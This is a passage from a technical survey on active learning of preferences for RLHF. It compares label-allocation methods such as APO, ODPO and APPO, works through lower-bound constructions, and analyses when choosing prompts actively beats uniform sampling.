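The weighted G-optimal design assigns most of its labels to a comparison where 95% of labels favour the same response. Measuring the reward difference of 3 accurately requires those labels, but a greedy policy needs only the sign of the difference. More precise weights can therefore make the allocation worse for the policy. The large gain comes from using the margin, or from dropping comparisons once the labels have established which response is better, as the previous section described.

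Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive version of their design. They found it harder to implement and analyse, and saw no benefit with two answers per question.

A learner can get part of the gain without waiting for every label. Scheid and colleagues suggest sending out a batch, refitting the model and using it to design the next batch. Batches of one give APO's setting, and a single batch of T gives ODPO's. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) lets the data determine the size of each batch. Its algorithm collects unlabelled pairs until the determinant of the corresponding information matrix has grown by a set factor, then uses a greedy D-optimal design to choose which pairs to label. Several labellers can then work in parallel.

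Zhao and Jun report that in 2025 Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO and gave a worst-case guarantee on the error in the estimated reward differences.

### Asking the same question fifty times

With 100 labels, the optimal design for the example pool assigns 50 to medicines, and all 50 must be repeated judgements of a single question. The other 50 go to cooking, where they can come from 50 different prompts because 6,000 prompts have the same feature difference.

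The theory allows a learner to query the same question any number of times because it treats every label as an independent draw with the same 77% chance of favouring the better response. Mukherjee and colleagues state this independence assumption explicitly. A labeller who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the earlier answer, so the 50 labels must come from many different people. If most of them share a misconception, for example that confident answers about medicines are reliable, more labels make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

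Labellers also differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and Liu and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that ignoring this variation can bias the estimated reward. In a common model, each labeller has a number β and prefers a to a′ with probability σ(β(r\*(x,a) − r\*(x,a′))). A labeller with β = 0 guesses at random, while one with a large β almost always picks the better response.

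Suppose half of the labellers guess and the other half have β = 2. If the true reward difference is 1.2, the better response gets 71% of the votes, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit estimates the difference as 0.89. If the true difference is 4, the better response gets 75%, and the estimate is 1.10. The estimated differences are no longer proportional to the true ones, so no linear reward fits them all.

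An optimal design makes this kind of error hard to detect. In the example pool, it uses two comparisons to estimate two parameters, so the fitted model can match almost any pair of win rates exactly. No labels are left to check whether the linear model also predicts the travel comparison. A developer who doubts the model may want to use some of the labels on comparisons that the design leaves out as redundant.

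Liu and colleagues' dual method chooses the labeller along with the comparison, and lets each labeller's parameter β depend on the subject of the prompt. By the determinant lemma, adding a label from a labeller with parameter β multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + β²σ′(β z·θ̂)‖z‖²_{H⁻¹}, so the learner picks the comparison and labeller that make this factor largest. If all labellers have β = 1, the ranking is the same as under the approximate information score of Houlsby and colleagues.

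The most consistent labeller isn't always the best choice. When two responses are equally good, a label from someone with β = 2 carries four times as much information as one from someone with β = 1. When their rewards differ by 3, the label from the person with β = 2 carries less than a quarter as much information as the other, because that person's answer is almost certain beforehand. The theory assumes every β is known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from earlier labels.

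### A stream that defeats every learner

Now suppose that prompts arrive one at a time. The learner can choose which two responses to compare, but it can't choose the prompt or return to it later. Scheid and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that no algorithm can then guarantee a small R(T) for every stream.

Their example has two features. Each of the first T − 1 prompts has the responses (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the last prompt has (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true parameter is either (0, 1) or (0, −1), so only the second feature affects the reward. The two responses to each of the first T − 1 prompts therefore have the same reward, and their labels are random. Only the single label for the last prompt is informative. The reward difference there is 2, and the better response wins 88% of the time. The learner is wrong about 12% of the time and then loses 2, so its expected loss is about 0.24 for any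 T.

Scheid and colleagues make the crucial assumption that an adversary may choose the responses that arrive. They avoid assuming that prompts are independent draws from one distribution. If they were, a direction that appears in 1% of prompts would give the learner about T/100 chances to request a label over T prompts, and the learner could eventually estimate that direction.

The result also depends on judging the policy by its worst prompt. If we instead average the loss over the T prompts in the stream, the last prompt adds only 0.24/T to the expected loss. A learner that could return to the last prompt, as APO and ODPO can, would request more labels for it.

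### APPO

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a stream in which the learner can decline to buy a label. Prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), does the following for each one:

1. Draw a baseline response uniformly at random.
2. For every response, compute an upper bound on its reward advantage over the baseline, and select the response with the highest bound.
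3. If the width of the selected pair is at most a threshold Γ, show the pair without asking for a label.
4. Otherwise, replace the selected response with one drawn from the current policy, request a label, and shift the policy towards responses with high upper bounds.

Ji and colleagues measure success by cumulative regret, counting only the reward lost by the selected response, not by the random baseline. They justify leaving out the baseline by assuming that users take the better of the responses they see.

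The guarantee depends on Δ, the smallest non-zero gap between the best response to a prompt and any other response to it:

Δ = min over x and a of { r\*(x,a\*) − r\*(x,a) }, leaving out gaps of zero.

In the example pool, Δ is 1.1, the gap for travel prompts. If Δ > 0 and Γ is of order Δ/√d, then with high probability the regret is Õ(d²/Δ) and the number of labels is Õ(d²/Δ²) (Theorem 5.1). Apart from possible logarithmic factors, neither bound grows with the number of prompts that arrive. An earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues had a label bound that also grew with the cube of the number of responses.

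Prompts without labels add no loss. With an ellipsoid of radius β (not the labeller parameter above), the response selected for such a prompt is worse than the best by at most 2β times the width of the pair, and so by at most 2βΓ. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that 2βΓ < Δ. No response has a loss strictly between zero and Δ, so the selected response must be a best one. To bound the number of labels, they use the elliptic potential lemma, which limits the sum of the squared widths of the labelled pairs. Each squared width is at least Γ², so the number of labels is at most of order d/Γ².

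The 2024 preprint has a gap at this point. APPO checks the width of one pair but labels another, because it replaces the selected response in step 4. The new pair may be narrow, while the proof assumes that every labelled pair is wide. Labelling the pair that failed the check repairs the argument. The loss in a labelled round is then also at most 2β times the width, and both bounds follow without the policy update. This repaired version doesn't need the prompts to be independent draws. It doesn't contradict Theorem 2 of Scheid and colleagues, because one bad round at the end of a stream has little effect on cumulative regret but can have a large effect on R(T).

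Suppose the example pool arrives as a stream, with the cooking questions first, then travel, then medicines. With λ = 1/16 and Γ = 0.2, the repaired algorithm requests 25 cooking labels, 20 travel labels and one medicines label, and skips the other 9,954 prompts. But after its only label, the medicines question still has a width of 0.88, more than four times the threshold Γ, and the question does not appear again in the stream.

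If even one prompt in the distribution has two responses whose rewards differ by 0.001, then Δ is at most 0.001 and 1/Δ² is at least a million, although choosing the worse of the two loses only 0.001 in reward. Scheid and colleagues avoid assuming such a gap because the difference between two responses can be arbitrarily small. Setting Γ in APPO also requires knowing Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values, but don't account for the labels this would use.

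A developer can avoid the problem by choosing an acceptable loss ε and setting Γ so that 2βΓ = ε. By the same argument, no unlabelled round then loses more than ε, and the number of labels is Õ(κ²d²/ε²). This depends on d and ε in the same way as the bound for APO, but has κ² where APO has κ. Ji and colleagues also have κ² in their bounds, but treat it as a constant. The other constants are so large that for the example pool, with κ = 57 and a 5% chance of failure, the label bound in the proof is in the trillions.

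Ji and colleagues called their regret bound constant in the preprint, but "instance-dependent" in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2025), which is a better description because the bound depends heavily on Δ. The theorem doesn't cover ADPO, their version of the algorithm for language models.

### Matching the method to the setting

| Prompts | When labels come back | Method | Guarantee, ignoring logarithms |
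|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | One at a time | APO | R(T) of order d√(κ/T) |
| Pool | All at once | ODPO, or Dope if labellers rank several answers | For ODPO, R(T) of order d/√T if T ≥ d² and θ\* has length at most 1 |
| Pool | In several rounds | The design algorithm of Zhao and Jun | Correct order of every pair, with a label count that depends on the margins |
| Pool, labellers of known reliability | In batches | The dual method of Liu and colleagues | Smallest ellipsoid volume as T grows |
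| Stream of random prompts | One at a time | APPO | Regret of order d²/Δ with d²/Δ² labels |
| Stream chosen by an adversary, judged by its worst prompt | Any | None | Expected loss stays above a constant |

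## What the bounds promise at a given budget

The guarantees for APO and ODPO both shrink like d/√T. To tell whether another algorithm could do better, we need a lower bound, which shows that for every algorithm there is some labelling problem on which its expected loss is at least a certain amount. Das et al. and Scheid et al. each prove a lower bound of order d/√T.

### A hypercube of responses

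In Theorem 2 of Das and colleagues, every prompt has the same 2^d responses. Each response has d features, each either ½ or −½, and each entry of θ\* is either 1/√T or −1/√T. The best response has features whose signs all match those of θ\*, and each mismatch lowers the reward by 1/√T.

The proof compares two parameters, θ and θ′, that differ only in the sign of one entry:

1. A final answer that sets this switch correctly for θ sets it wrongly for θ′. The learner can do well on both only if the labels reveal which parameter is the true one.
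2. Each label reveals very little. For any pair of responses, the reward differences under θ and θ′ are at most 2/√T apart. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is then at most 1/(2T) per label and ½ for all T labels.
3. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the error probabilities under θ and θ′ add up to at least ½e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.30, so their average is at least 0.15.
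4. The same holds for every switch. Averaged over all 2^d parameters, the learner therefore sets at least 0.15d switches wrongly, and at least one θ\* is as bad as the average.

For that θ\*, the expected loss is at least 0.15 d/√T. Das and colleagues give twice this constant because they count a loss of 2/√T for a wrong switch in their last line, but the rate is the same. With d = 16 and T = 10,000, guessing without labels loses 0.08 on average, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below 0.024.

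Every prompt offers the same responses with the same features, so it makes no difference which prompts the learner labels. The theorem limits how fast anyone can learn from comparisons, but it does not show that choosing prompts actively is better than choosing them at random. Das and colleagues make that case with a separate theorem about uniform sampling.

The construction must also satisfy the upper bound's assumptions, which limit feature vectors to length 1 and θ\* to length S. A corner of this hypercube has length √d/2, which exceeds 1 when d is greater than 4. Multiplying the features by 2/√d and θ\* by √d/2 gives the corners length 1 without changing any reward. But θ\* then has length d/(2√T), which is at most S only if T is at least d²/(4S²).

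Scheid and colleagues start from features of length 1. Their Theorem 3 uses features of ±1/√d and parameters with entries ±√(d/T), and assumes T ≥ d² so that θ\* has length at most 1. For d ≥ 16, it gives a loss of at least

d e^(−5) / (4√T) ≈ 0.0017 d/√T.

One step of the proof holds only for T ≥ 16d², because it assumes that no reward difference exceeds ½. The rescaled construction of Das and colleagues avoids this gap and gives a constant 90 times larger (0.15) for all T ≥ d²/4 when S = 1.

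With fewer than d²/4 labels, the same argument works with a θ\* of length 1 (this extension is not in either paper). The expected loss is then at least 0.30, compared with 1 for guessing. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, d²/4 is 4.2 million labels. So no method can guarantee a small loss on every problem of dimension d with far fewer than the roughly d² labels that ODPO's guarantee requires.

Real pools are easier than the hypercube, which has 2^4096 responses when d = 4,096. A developer with 10,000 pairs could ignore the features and buy 100 labels for each pair, a million in total. That would be enough to estimate each small reward difference to within about 0.4.

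### What it means for the bounds to match

APO's upper bound is Õ(d√(κ/T)) and the lower bound is Ω(d/√T), so they match in d and T up to constants and logarithmic factors. If κ and S are fixed, no algorithm can guarantee a rate of √d/√T or d/T on every problem. The ratio between the two bounds can still be very large because of those constants and logarithmic factors.

The lower bound also doesn't imply that the loss on a given pool shrinks as slowly as 1/√T. In the hypercube, θ\* depends on the budget, and a larger T comes with smaller rewards that are harder to detect. In a real pool, the reward differences stay the same as labels accumulate. Suppose the learner decides the medicines question in the example pool by majority vote. The majority favours the wrong response 1.6% of the time with 13 labels, and about once in 70,000 times with 51. Roughly quadrupling the labels therefore cuts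 the expected loss by a factor of about 1,000, while the 1/√T rate would only halve it.

### Whether √κ is unavoidable

The upper bound contains √κ and the lower bound does not. The hypercube cannot be used to determine which is right, because all its reward differences are small when T is large, so every label is close to a coin flip.

Das and colleagues believe the √κ factor is unavoidable. The best guarantees for logistic bandits, where a learner picks one option at a time and sees a yes or no, barely depend on κ, but they measure loss as a difference in the probability of a yes, whereas R(T) is a difference in reward. If a reward difference is 6 and the learner estimates 4, it is wrong by 2 in reward but by only 1.6 percentage points in win probability. They therefore conjecture that the lower bound can be raised to Ω(d√(κ/T)). A few months later, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement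 Learning* still had √κ in its guarantee, which requires on the order of κd³/ε² labels for a loss of ε.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the factor comes partly from comparing good responses with bad ones. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 6 and 7 and a poor one has a reward of 0. The good responses beat the poor one 99.75% and 99.91% of the time, so comparing each with the poor one hardly shows which is better. When the two good responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

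Their algorithm therefore trains a policy against a fixed opponent, uses that policy as the next opponent, and repeats this about R_max times, where R_max is the range of the rewards. The number of labels grows like R_max⁷, whereas Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that exponential growth might be unavoidable. The improvement matters only for very large ranges, since R_max⁷ exceeds e^(R_max) until R_max is about 21. The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, which is generally false when rewards are linear. Its bound is on the average loss over prompts.

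Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the linear reward. Prompts arrive at random, and their algorithm chooses which responses the labeller compares. For pairs, it picks the one with the largest product of slope and squared width, whereas APO looks at width alone. The average suboptimality is

Õ( d/√T + d² e^(6B)/T ),

where B is the largest length allowed for θ\*. The exponential factor now appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/T, and Lee and colleagues call its presence in earlier leading terms an artifact of loose analysis. But the 1/T term can dominate for a very long time. With B = 4 and d = 2, as in the example pool, it is the larger of the two until the budget exceeds 10²¹ labels.

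Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) challenge the reasoning of Das and colleagues most directly, in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*. They measure loss in reward, as R(T) does, and prove a cumulative regret bound of Õ(d√T + κd³) for linear rewards. The term that grows with T has no κ. It depends instead on the slope of the logistic function at the best choice. If a learner shows one option at a time and the best option gets a yes 99.9% of the time, that slope is tiny, which does increase a loss measured in reward. With comparisons, the best choice is the best response paired with itself, so the reward difference is zero and the slope is ¼, its largest possible value.

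Ben Yahmed and colleagues study a single set of options without prompts, so their theorem doesn't cover R(T). The idea still carries over, though none of these papers makes the argument. Suppose the learner first queries by width, as APO does, until it has estimated every reward difference in the pool to within ½. This takes on the order of κd² labels, ignoring logarithms and powers of S. From then on, the reward of the policy's response to any prompt is at most ½ below that of the best response, so the slope for that pair of responses is at least 0.235.

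The learner then switches to choosing the pair with the largest product of slope and squared width. The elliptic potential lemma shows that this product becomes small for every pair in the pool. The slope is never tiny for the pair formed by the best response and the policy's response, so the width of that pair must be small. R(T) is therefore Õ(d/√T), with no √κ factor.

If this is right, the conjectured lower bound can hold only up to about κd² labels, a range where d√(κ/T) is already at least 1. The number of labels needed for a loss of ε would fall from about κd²/ε² to κd² + d²/ε². For the example pool with ε = 0.1, it would fall from 22,800 to 628, ignoring constants and logarithms.

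The initial κd² term may be harder to remove. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) study how to find the best option in logistic bandits with as few queries as possible. They prove that an additive term proportional to κ is necessary for some families of problems, and that some problems require a number of samples exponential in d even when the best option is much better than the rest. It is not yet known whether the same holds for a learner that can choose both the prompt and the two responses.

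### The bounds in numbers

Scheid and colleagues give explicit constants, so one can calculate what ODPO's guarantee is worth. If the design comes within a factor of 3/2 of the optimum and λ = 1/d, their Corollary 1 bounds the expected loss by

30 (d + 2)/√T × √log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T.

Under these assumptions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no policy's reward can be more than 2 below the best policy's. The table lists values of this formula and the two lower bounds.

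| Features d | Labels T | Lower bound, Scheid and colleagues | Lower bound, Das and colleagues, rescaled | Upper bound for ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0024 | 1.95 |
| 16 | 100,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.00024 | 0.23 |
| 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 0.0017 | 0.15 | 93 |

Even a policy that always gives the worst response has an expected loss of at most 2, so a bound above 2 guarantees nothing. With 16 features, the bound falls below 2 at about 945,000 labels and is still 1.95 at a million. With 4,096 features, the theorem starts to apply at about 17 million labels, but the bound stays above 2 until about 68 billion.

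Suppose a developer with 16 features wants an expected loss of at most 0.1 on every problem that meets the assumptions. The upper bound shows that about 570 million labels are enough, and the rescaled lower bound shows that at least about 590 are needed. The usual large-sample formula suggests that about 3,000 would be enough for the hypercube itself. The number needed is probably much closer to the lower bound than to the upper, but neither theorem establishes that.

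APO's guarantee contains an unspecified constant C. With S = 4 and a 5% chance of failure, even C = 1 gives a bound of 17.6 for the example pool after 10,000 labels. The bound falls to 1.2, the largest loss possible in that pool, only after about five million labels. With the usual large-sample intervals, however, about 100 labels are normally enough to identify every better response.

Upper bounds are this loose because they hold for every allowed θ\* and every pool, and because each step of the proof loosens the bound by a constant factor. For instance, Lee and colleagues replace the inverse of one slope with a constant that is about three times too large. Such steps don't affect the rate, so authors have little reason to tighten them.

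### Planning a labelling budget

A developer can better estimate how many labels they need by labelling a small pilot batch, computing the large-sample interval for the widest pair, and extrapolating with the 1/√T rate. In the example pool, 100 labels give an interval of about ±0.66 for the medicines difference, so about 400 should narrow it to ±0.33. This assumes the reward model is roughly correct, which the developer can check on comparisons left out of the fit.

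Because the worst-case loss is proportional to d/√T, halving the number of features, d, cuts the labels needed for a given loss by a factor of four. Projecting 4,096 features down to 36, the number that Mukherjee and colleagues used in one experiment, would cut them by a factor of about 13,000. However, the reward may no longer be linear in the remaining features, and additional labels don't remove that error.

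The proofs also help identify which comparisons to label, because the difference that matters for each prompt is between its best response and the one the policy gives. Once a policy is reasonably good, both responses are good, and a label that compares them directly is informative because its outcome is uncertain. Labels that compare a good response with an obviously bad one mostly confirm what the developer already knows, even when the interval for that reward difference is the longest in the pool.

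## What uniform prompt sampling can achieve

Labelling projects usually draw their prompts at random, so the case for APO depends on how poorly random sampling can perform. A uniform learner draws T prompts at random, picks two responses to each by any method, fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and then answers each prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward. Das and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for some prompt pools, if T is far smaller than the number of prompts, this learner's worst-prompt suboptimality almost certainly exceeds some constant.

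### A pool with one odd prompt

The 2024 preprint, where this is Theorem 3.2, gives the proof in full. Every prompt in the pool has two responses. For N − 1 ordinary prompts, the feature difference between the better response and the worse one is z = (1, 0). For one odd prompt it is z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameter θ\* = α(1/2, √3/2) lies halfway between these two directions, so the reward difference is α/2 for every prompt. The argument then runs as follows:

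1. The learner never draws the odd prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
2. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1). Each label on an ordinary prompt then favours the better response with probability exactly 1 − 1/N, so all T labels do so with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. If both of these happen, the best-fitting θ of length at most α is (α, 0), which points straight along the ordinary direction.
4. This estimate puts the reward difference at α for the ordinary prompts, which has the right sign, and at −α/2 for the odd prompt, which has the wrong one. The policy gives the worse response there and loses α/2.

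Both events happen together with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For N = 10,000 and T = 100, this bound is 0.98, and the loss is log 9,999 ≈ 9.2.

This theorem and APO's guarantee don't together show that APO succeeds where uniform sampling fails. The proof requires a very long θ\*, which makes APO's bound too large to be informative. Here α is 18.4, so reward differences of up to 18.4 are possible and κ is about 10⁸. If the constant C in APO's bound is 1 and the allowed chance of failure is 5%, the bound after 100 labels is about 430,000. No policy can lose more than 9.2 in this pool, and the bound falls below that only after about 40 trillion labels. A larger pool doesn't help, because κ grows like N².

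(The pool also breaks the assumption that the entries of θ\* sum to zero. With two features, that assumption would leave only multiples of (1, −1), and labels on ordinary prompts would settle the odd one too. Adding a third feature and rotating the example into the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) fixes this.)

APO does very well on this pool, although its guarantee is vacuous. If it queries an ordinary prompt first, the odd prompt then has the widest interval, so APO queries it next. If the better response wins both times, the new estimate is exactly θ\*. APO's policy uses the average of its estimates, so errors in the first ones take a little longer to correct, but after four labels the policy answers every prompt correctly with probability 0.9997.

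### Repairing the example

A shorter θ\* gives a real separation. The calculation below is not from either version of the paper.

With the same pool but α = 2, θ\* = (1, √3). Every reward difference is 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and κ is only 9.5. With 100 labels and 10,000 prompts, a uniform learner still misses the one odd prompt with probability 0.99. When it does, the labels no longer all agree, and they give a good estimate of θ₁, close to 1, but no information about θ₂.

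Many values of θ₂ now fit equally well, and the definition of a uniform learner doesn't specify which to choose. The usual choice is the fit with the smallest norm, and adding a very small regularisation term gives the same result. In that fit θ₂ is 0, and the estimated difference for the odd prompt is about −0.5, so the policy gives the worse response and loses 1.

Changing how the learner breaks the tie would not solve this problem. The parameter (1, −√3) also gives ordinary prompts a reward difference of 1, but for the odd prompt it makes the other response better by 2. Without a label on the odd prompt, the learner cannot tell this parameter from the original one. Any rule it uses, even a random one, therefore has an expected loss of at least 2/3 on that prompt under one of the two parameters.

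APO's bound now shrinks as the number of labels grows and doesn't depend on the number of prompts. With a pool of 100 million prompts and a budget of a million labels, uniform sampling still misses the odd prompt with probability 0.99 and loses 1, while APO's bound is 0.34 if C = 1. So choosing prompts provably helps on some pools, even when no comparison is very lopsided.

However, the loss occurs on only one prompt. If users send all 10,000 prompts equally often, uniform sampling's average suboptimality in the repaired example is 0.0001.

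### When the budget exceeds the number of prompts

The problem is not trivial even when the number of labels, T, equals the number of prompts, N. Das and colleagues assume that T is much smaller than N because otherwise one can collect data for every prompt and "the setting becomes trivial". But a learner who draws 10,000 times from 10,000 prompts, with replacement, has a 37% chance of missing any particular one. Even if the learner labels every prompt exactly once, the single label on the odd prompt favours the worse response 27% of the time.

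The table shows how the uniform learner does in the repaired example with N = 10,000. It assumes that the learner has estimated θ₁ accurately, uses the majority label on the odd prompt, and tosses a coin if the labels are tied.

| Labels T | Average number on the odd prompt | Chance of never drawing it | Chance of answering it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 53% |
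| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 7% |
| 250,000 | 25 | Almost 0 | 1% |

A learner who can choose prompts would give the odd prompt 25 labels out of a budget of 50. That budget is 5,000 times smaller than 250,000.

A budget far below N can also be enough. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts shared the odd direction, 1,000 random labels would include about ten in that direction. The size of T relative to N matters in the theorem only because exactly one prompt is odd. In general, the learner needs enough labels in every direction that affects an answer, and a single number measures how well random sampling provides them.

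### The design value of uniform sampling

Under a design q, the squared width of z after T labels is about zᵀV(q)⁻¹z/T, where V(q) is the average information per label. Define the design value as the largest numerator in the pool:

g(q) = max over z of zᵀV(q)⁻¹z.

The error in the worst reward difference then scales as √(g/T). By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the best design has g = d. For uniform sampling with one pair per prompt, g lies between d and N. It can't exceed N because each prompt adds z zᵀ/N to the matrix by itself, which is enough to keep its own value at or below N. (If the differences in the pool don't span all d dimensions, d stands for the number they do span.)

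In the pool with one odd prompt, uniform sampling reaches the upper limit. The odd prompt has a value of 10,000 under uniform sampling and 2 under the best design, which gives the ratio of 5,000 found above.

The original example pool is less extreme, although it too has only one question about medicines:

| Prompt | Value under uniform sampling | Value under the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1.66 | 2 |
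| Travel | 2.46 | 1.28 |
| Medicines | 222 | 2 |

The medicines value is 222 rather than 10,000 because the 3,999 travel prompts also differ slightly in caution. These prompts provide most of a uniform learner's information about the medicines question. The medicines difference is 1.2, and after 1,000 random labels the usual large-sample formula gives its estimate a standard error of 1.1, so the learner gets the question wrong about one time in seven. Uniform sampling needs about 11,000 labels to match the precision of 100 well-chosen ones.

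The same reasoning yields a guarantee for uniform sampling. The radius γ from Lemma 1 holds however the learner chooses its queries, so only the widths need a new argument. A standard inequality for sums of random matrices shows that about 6.5 g log(d/δ) random labels are enough for every squared width to be at most twice its expected size, with probability at least 1 − δ. From then on,

R(T) ≤ γ √(2κg/T).

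Apart from constants and logarithms, APO's bound is the same as this one with d in place of g. Both fall as 1/√T, but uniform sampling needs about g/d times as many labels for the same worst-prompt guarantee.

But g also determines when the 1/√T rate begins. With a 5% chance of failure, the inequality requires about 5,300 labels for the example pool and 240,000 for the pool with one odd prompt. With fewer labels, uniform sampling may not have reached every direction, and its loss can stay constant, as in Theorem 1. Das and colleagues write that a uniform learner's performance "may not increase with an increasing budget". For a fixed pool, this can be true only until the budget is large enough to reach the rare directions.

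### The average prompt

Uniform sampling looks much better if we judge the policy by its average loss. For any design q, the average of zᵀV(q)⁻¹z weighted by the design's shares is d, a fact used in the argument for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. The uniform design u gives every prompt an equal share, so the unweighted average of zᵀV(u)⁻¹z over the pool is d. In the pool with one odd prompt, 9,999 values of about 1 and one value of 10,000 average to 2. In the example pool, the values 1.66, 2.46 and 222 also average to 2 when weighted by the number of prompts with each value.

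Bounding the loss by radius times width, as in APO's proof, then gives the following once uniform sampling has reached every direction:

average suboptimality ≤ γ √(2κd/T).

This is Õ(d√(κ/T)), the same rate that APO guarantees for the worst prompt. A developer who cares only about average performance can therefore get that rate by sampling prompts uniformly, provided that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the pool.

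If the mix of prompts people send differs from the mix in the pool, the average can be higher. Suppose medicines questions make up 5% of use but still one prompt in 10,000 of the pool. The average value is then 0.05 × 222 plus about 1.9 for the other prompts, or about 13 instead of 2. Uniform sampling therefore needs about 6.5 times as many labels. The developer can fix this without active learning by drawing prompts in proportion to how often people send them. Medicines questions then get 5% of the labels, and the average is 2 again.

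Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove a more precise version of the average result for a class of models that includes logistic regression. They measure how much worse the fitted model predicts labels than the true model does, averaged over the pool. With m labels, this error is essentially proportional to trace(I_q⁻¹ I_u)/m, where I_q and I_u are the information matrices under the design and under uniform sampling, both including the slopes σ′. For uniform sampling, the trace is again d. Researchers had already used this trace as an objective for active learning, under the name Fisher information ratio, as *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (2016) describes.

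### Choosing prompts to improve the average

The trace can be much smaller than d under a better design. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example for linear regression that, with d = 100, corresponds to a pool of 10,000 prompts. The responses differ only in the first feature for 9,901 of the prompts, and only in a feature unique to that prompt for each of the other 99. The table compares four ways to allocate the labels. Its last column assumes that every reward difference is 1 and that the learner guesses when it has no labels for a feature (the arithmetic is not from the paper).

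| Design | Share for the common comparison | Share for each rare one | Average value | Largest value | Average loss after 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.0% | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0047 |
| Best for the worst prompt | 1% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.065 |
| Best for the average value | 50.1% | 0.50% | 3.9 | 199 | 0.0012 |
| Half uniform, half worst-prompt design | 50.0% | 0.51% | 3.9 | 198 | 0.0012 |

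The design that is best for the worst prompt does 14 times worse on average than uniform sampling. It gives the common comparison only ten labels, although 99% of the prompts depend on it. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) make the same criticism of worst-prompt designs in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*. The average value under such a design is at most d, and in this example it equals d.

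They propose to minimise the average value directly. Unlike in preference learning, the learner in their setting observes a noisy reward for one response at a time. They write the problem as a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve, and draw all the queries at once from the solution. Their guarantee replaces d with the smallest average value that any design can reach. In a version of the example above, this value is at most 4, whatever d is. The bound on the average loss is then up to √d times smaller than the bounds for methods that take prompts at random.

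This is consistent with the claim that uniform sampling has the best possible rate, because that claim is about the hardest pool. Brunskill and colleagues point out that a pool may contain only one prompt, which leaves nothing to choose, so the older lower bounds still apply.

The factor √d also compares two upper bounds, and it overstates the gain in this example. The proofs replace the average width by the square root of the average squared width, which is 10/√T for uniform sampling in the table. Uniform sampling's average width is 1.99/√T once the budget is large enough to reach all 100 features, and the best design for the average value reduces this to 1.54/√T. Uniform sampling therefore needs about 1.7 times as many labels to match that design, not 25 times. The advantage is larger at 1,000 labels, where the design's average loss is 0.0012 and uniform sampling's is 0.0047, because uniform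 sampling has reached only about a tenth of the rare prompts by then.

The method also did well when Brunskill and colleagues tested it on real data, the records of 5,650 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The learner picks a low, medium or high dose for each patient. Choosing the patients as well as the doses often reached a similar error rate with 5,000 fewer observations than taking patients at random. A linear reward probably doesn't fit these data exactly, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on a perfect model. But observing whether a dose was correct is more informative than learning which of two doses someone prefers.

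### More than two responses

When each prompt has 16 responses rather than a single pair, a learner that samples prompts uniformly still has to choose which two to compare, and this choice can matter more than the choice of prompts. For example, if only one of the 16 responses is cautious, a random pair has a one in eight chance of including it.

In *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021) study this setting, again with directly observed rewards. Prompts arrive at random and the learner chooses only the response. They warn that choosing responses at random can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with d. The simplest method they discuss queries the response with the largest width, regardless of the rewards observed so far. About d²/ε² labels are then enough for an average loss of order ε, which matches the lower bound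 up to logarithmic factors.

The proof is close to the one for APO, and it carries over to preferences if one replaces the widest response by the widest pair:

1. As in APO's proof, the average of the queried widths over T rounds is of order √(d/T), ignoring logarithms.
2. In each round the prompt is a random draw. The width of its widest pair is therefore, in expectation, the average of that quantity over all prompts. With enough rounds, the queried widths closely track these averages.
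3. Under the unweighted matrix, widths only shrink. The average in the last round is therefore no larger than the mean over all rounds, and so also of order √(d/T).

To bound average suboptimality across prompts, an algorithm can draw prompts uniformly at random instead of searching the whole pool for the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, as APO does. It then chooses only which two responses to compare for each prompt. Multiplying the average uncertainty of these pairs by the confidence radius and √κ gives an average suboptimality of Õ(d√(κ/T)) for preference feedback.

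Brunskill and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive at random, no choice of responses can reduce the average squared width below d/T in expectation. The argument also doesn't bound the error on the worst prompt. Zanette and colleagues note that the error over all possible prompts may stay large if some directions are rarely available.

Pairs can also be chosen before any labels are collected. Zanette and colleagues run their method on unlabeled past prompts, store the sequence of selection rules it produces, and then apply one of these rules, chosen at random, to each new prompt. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) calls the aim of such methods distributional G-optimality and gives a simpler procedure.

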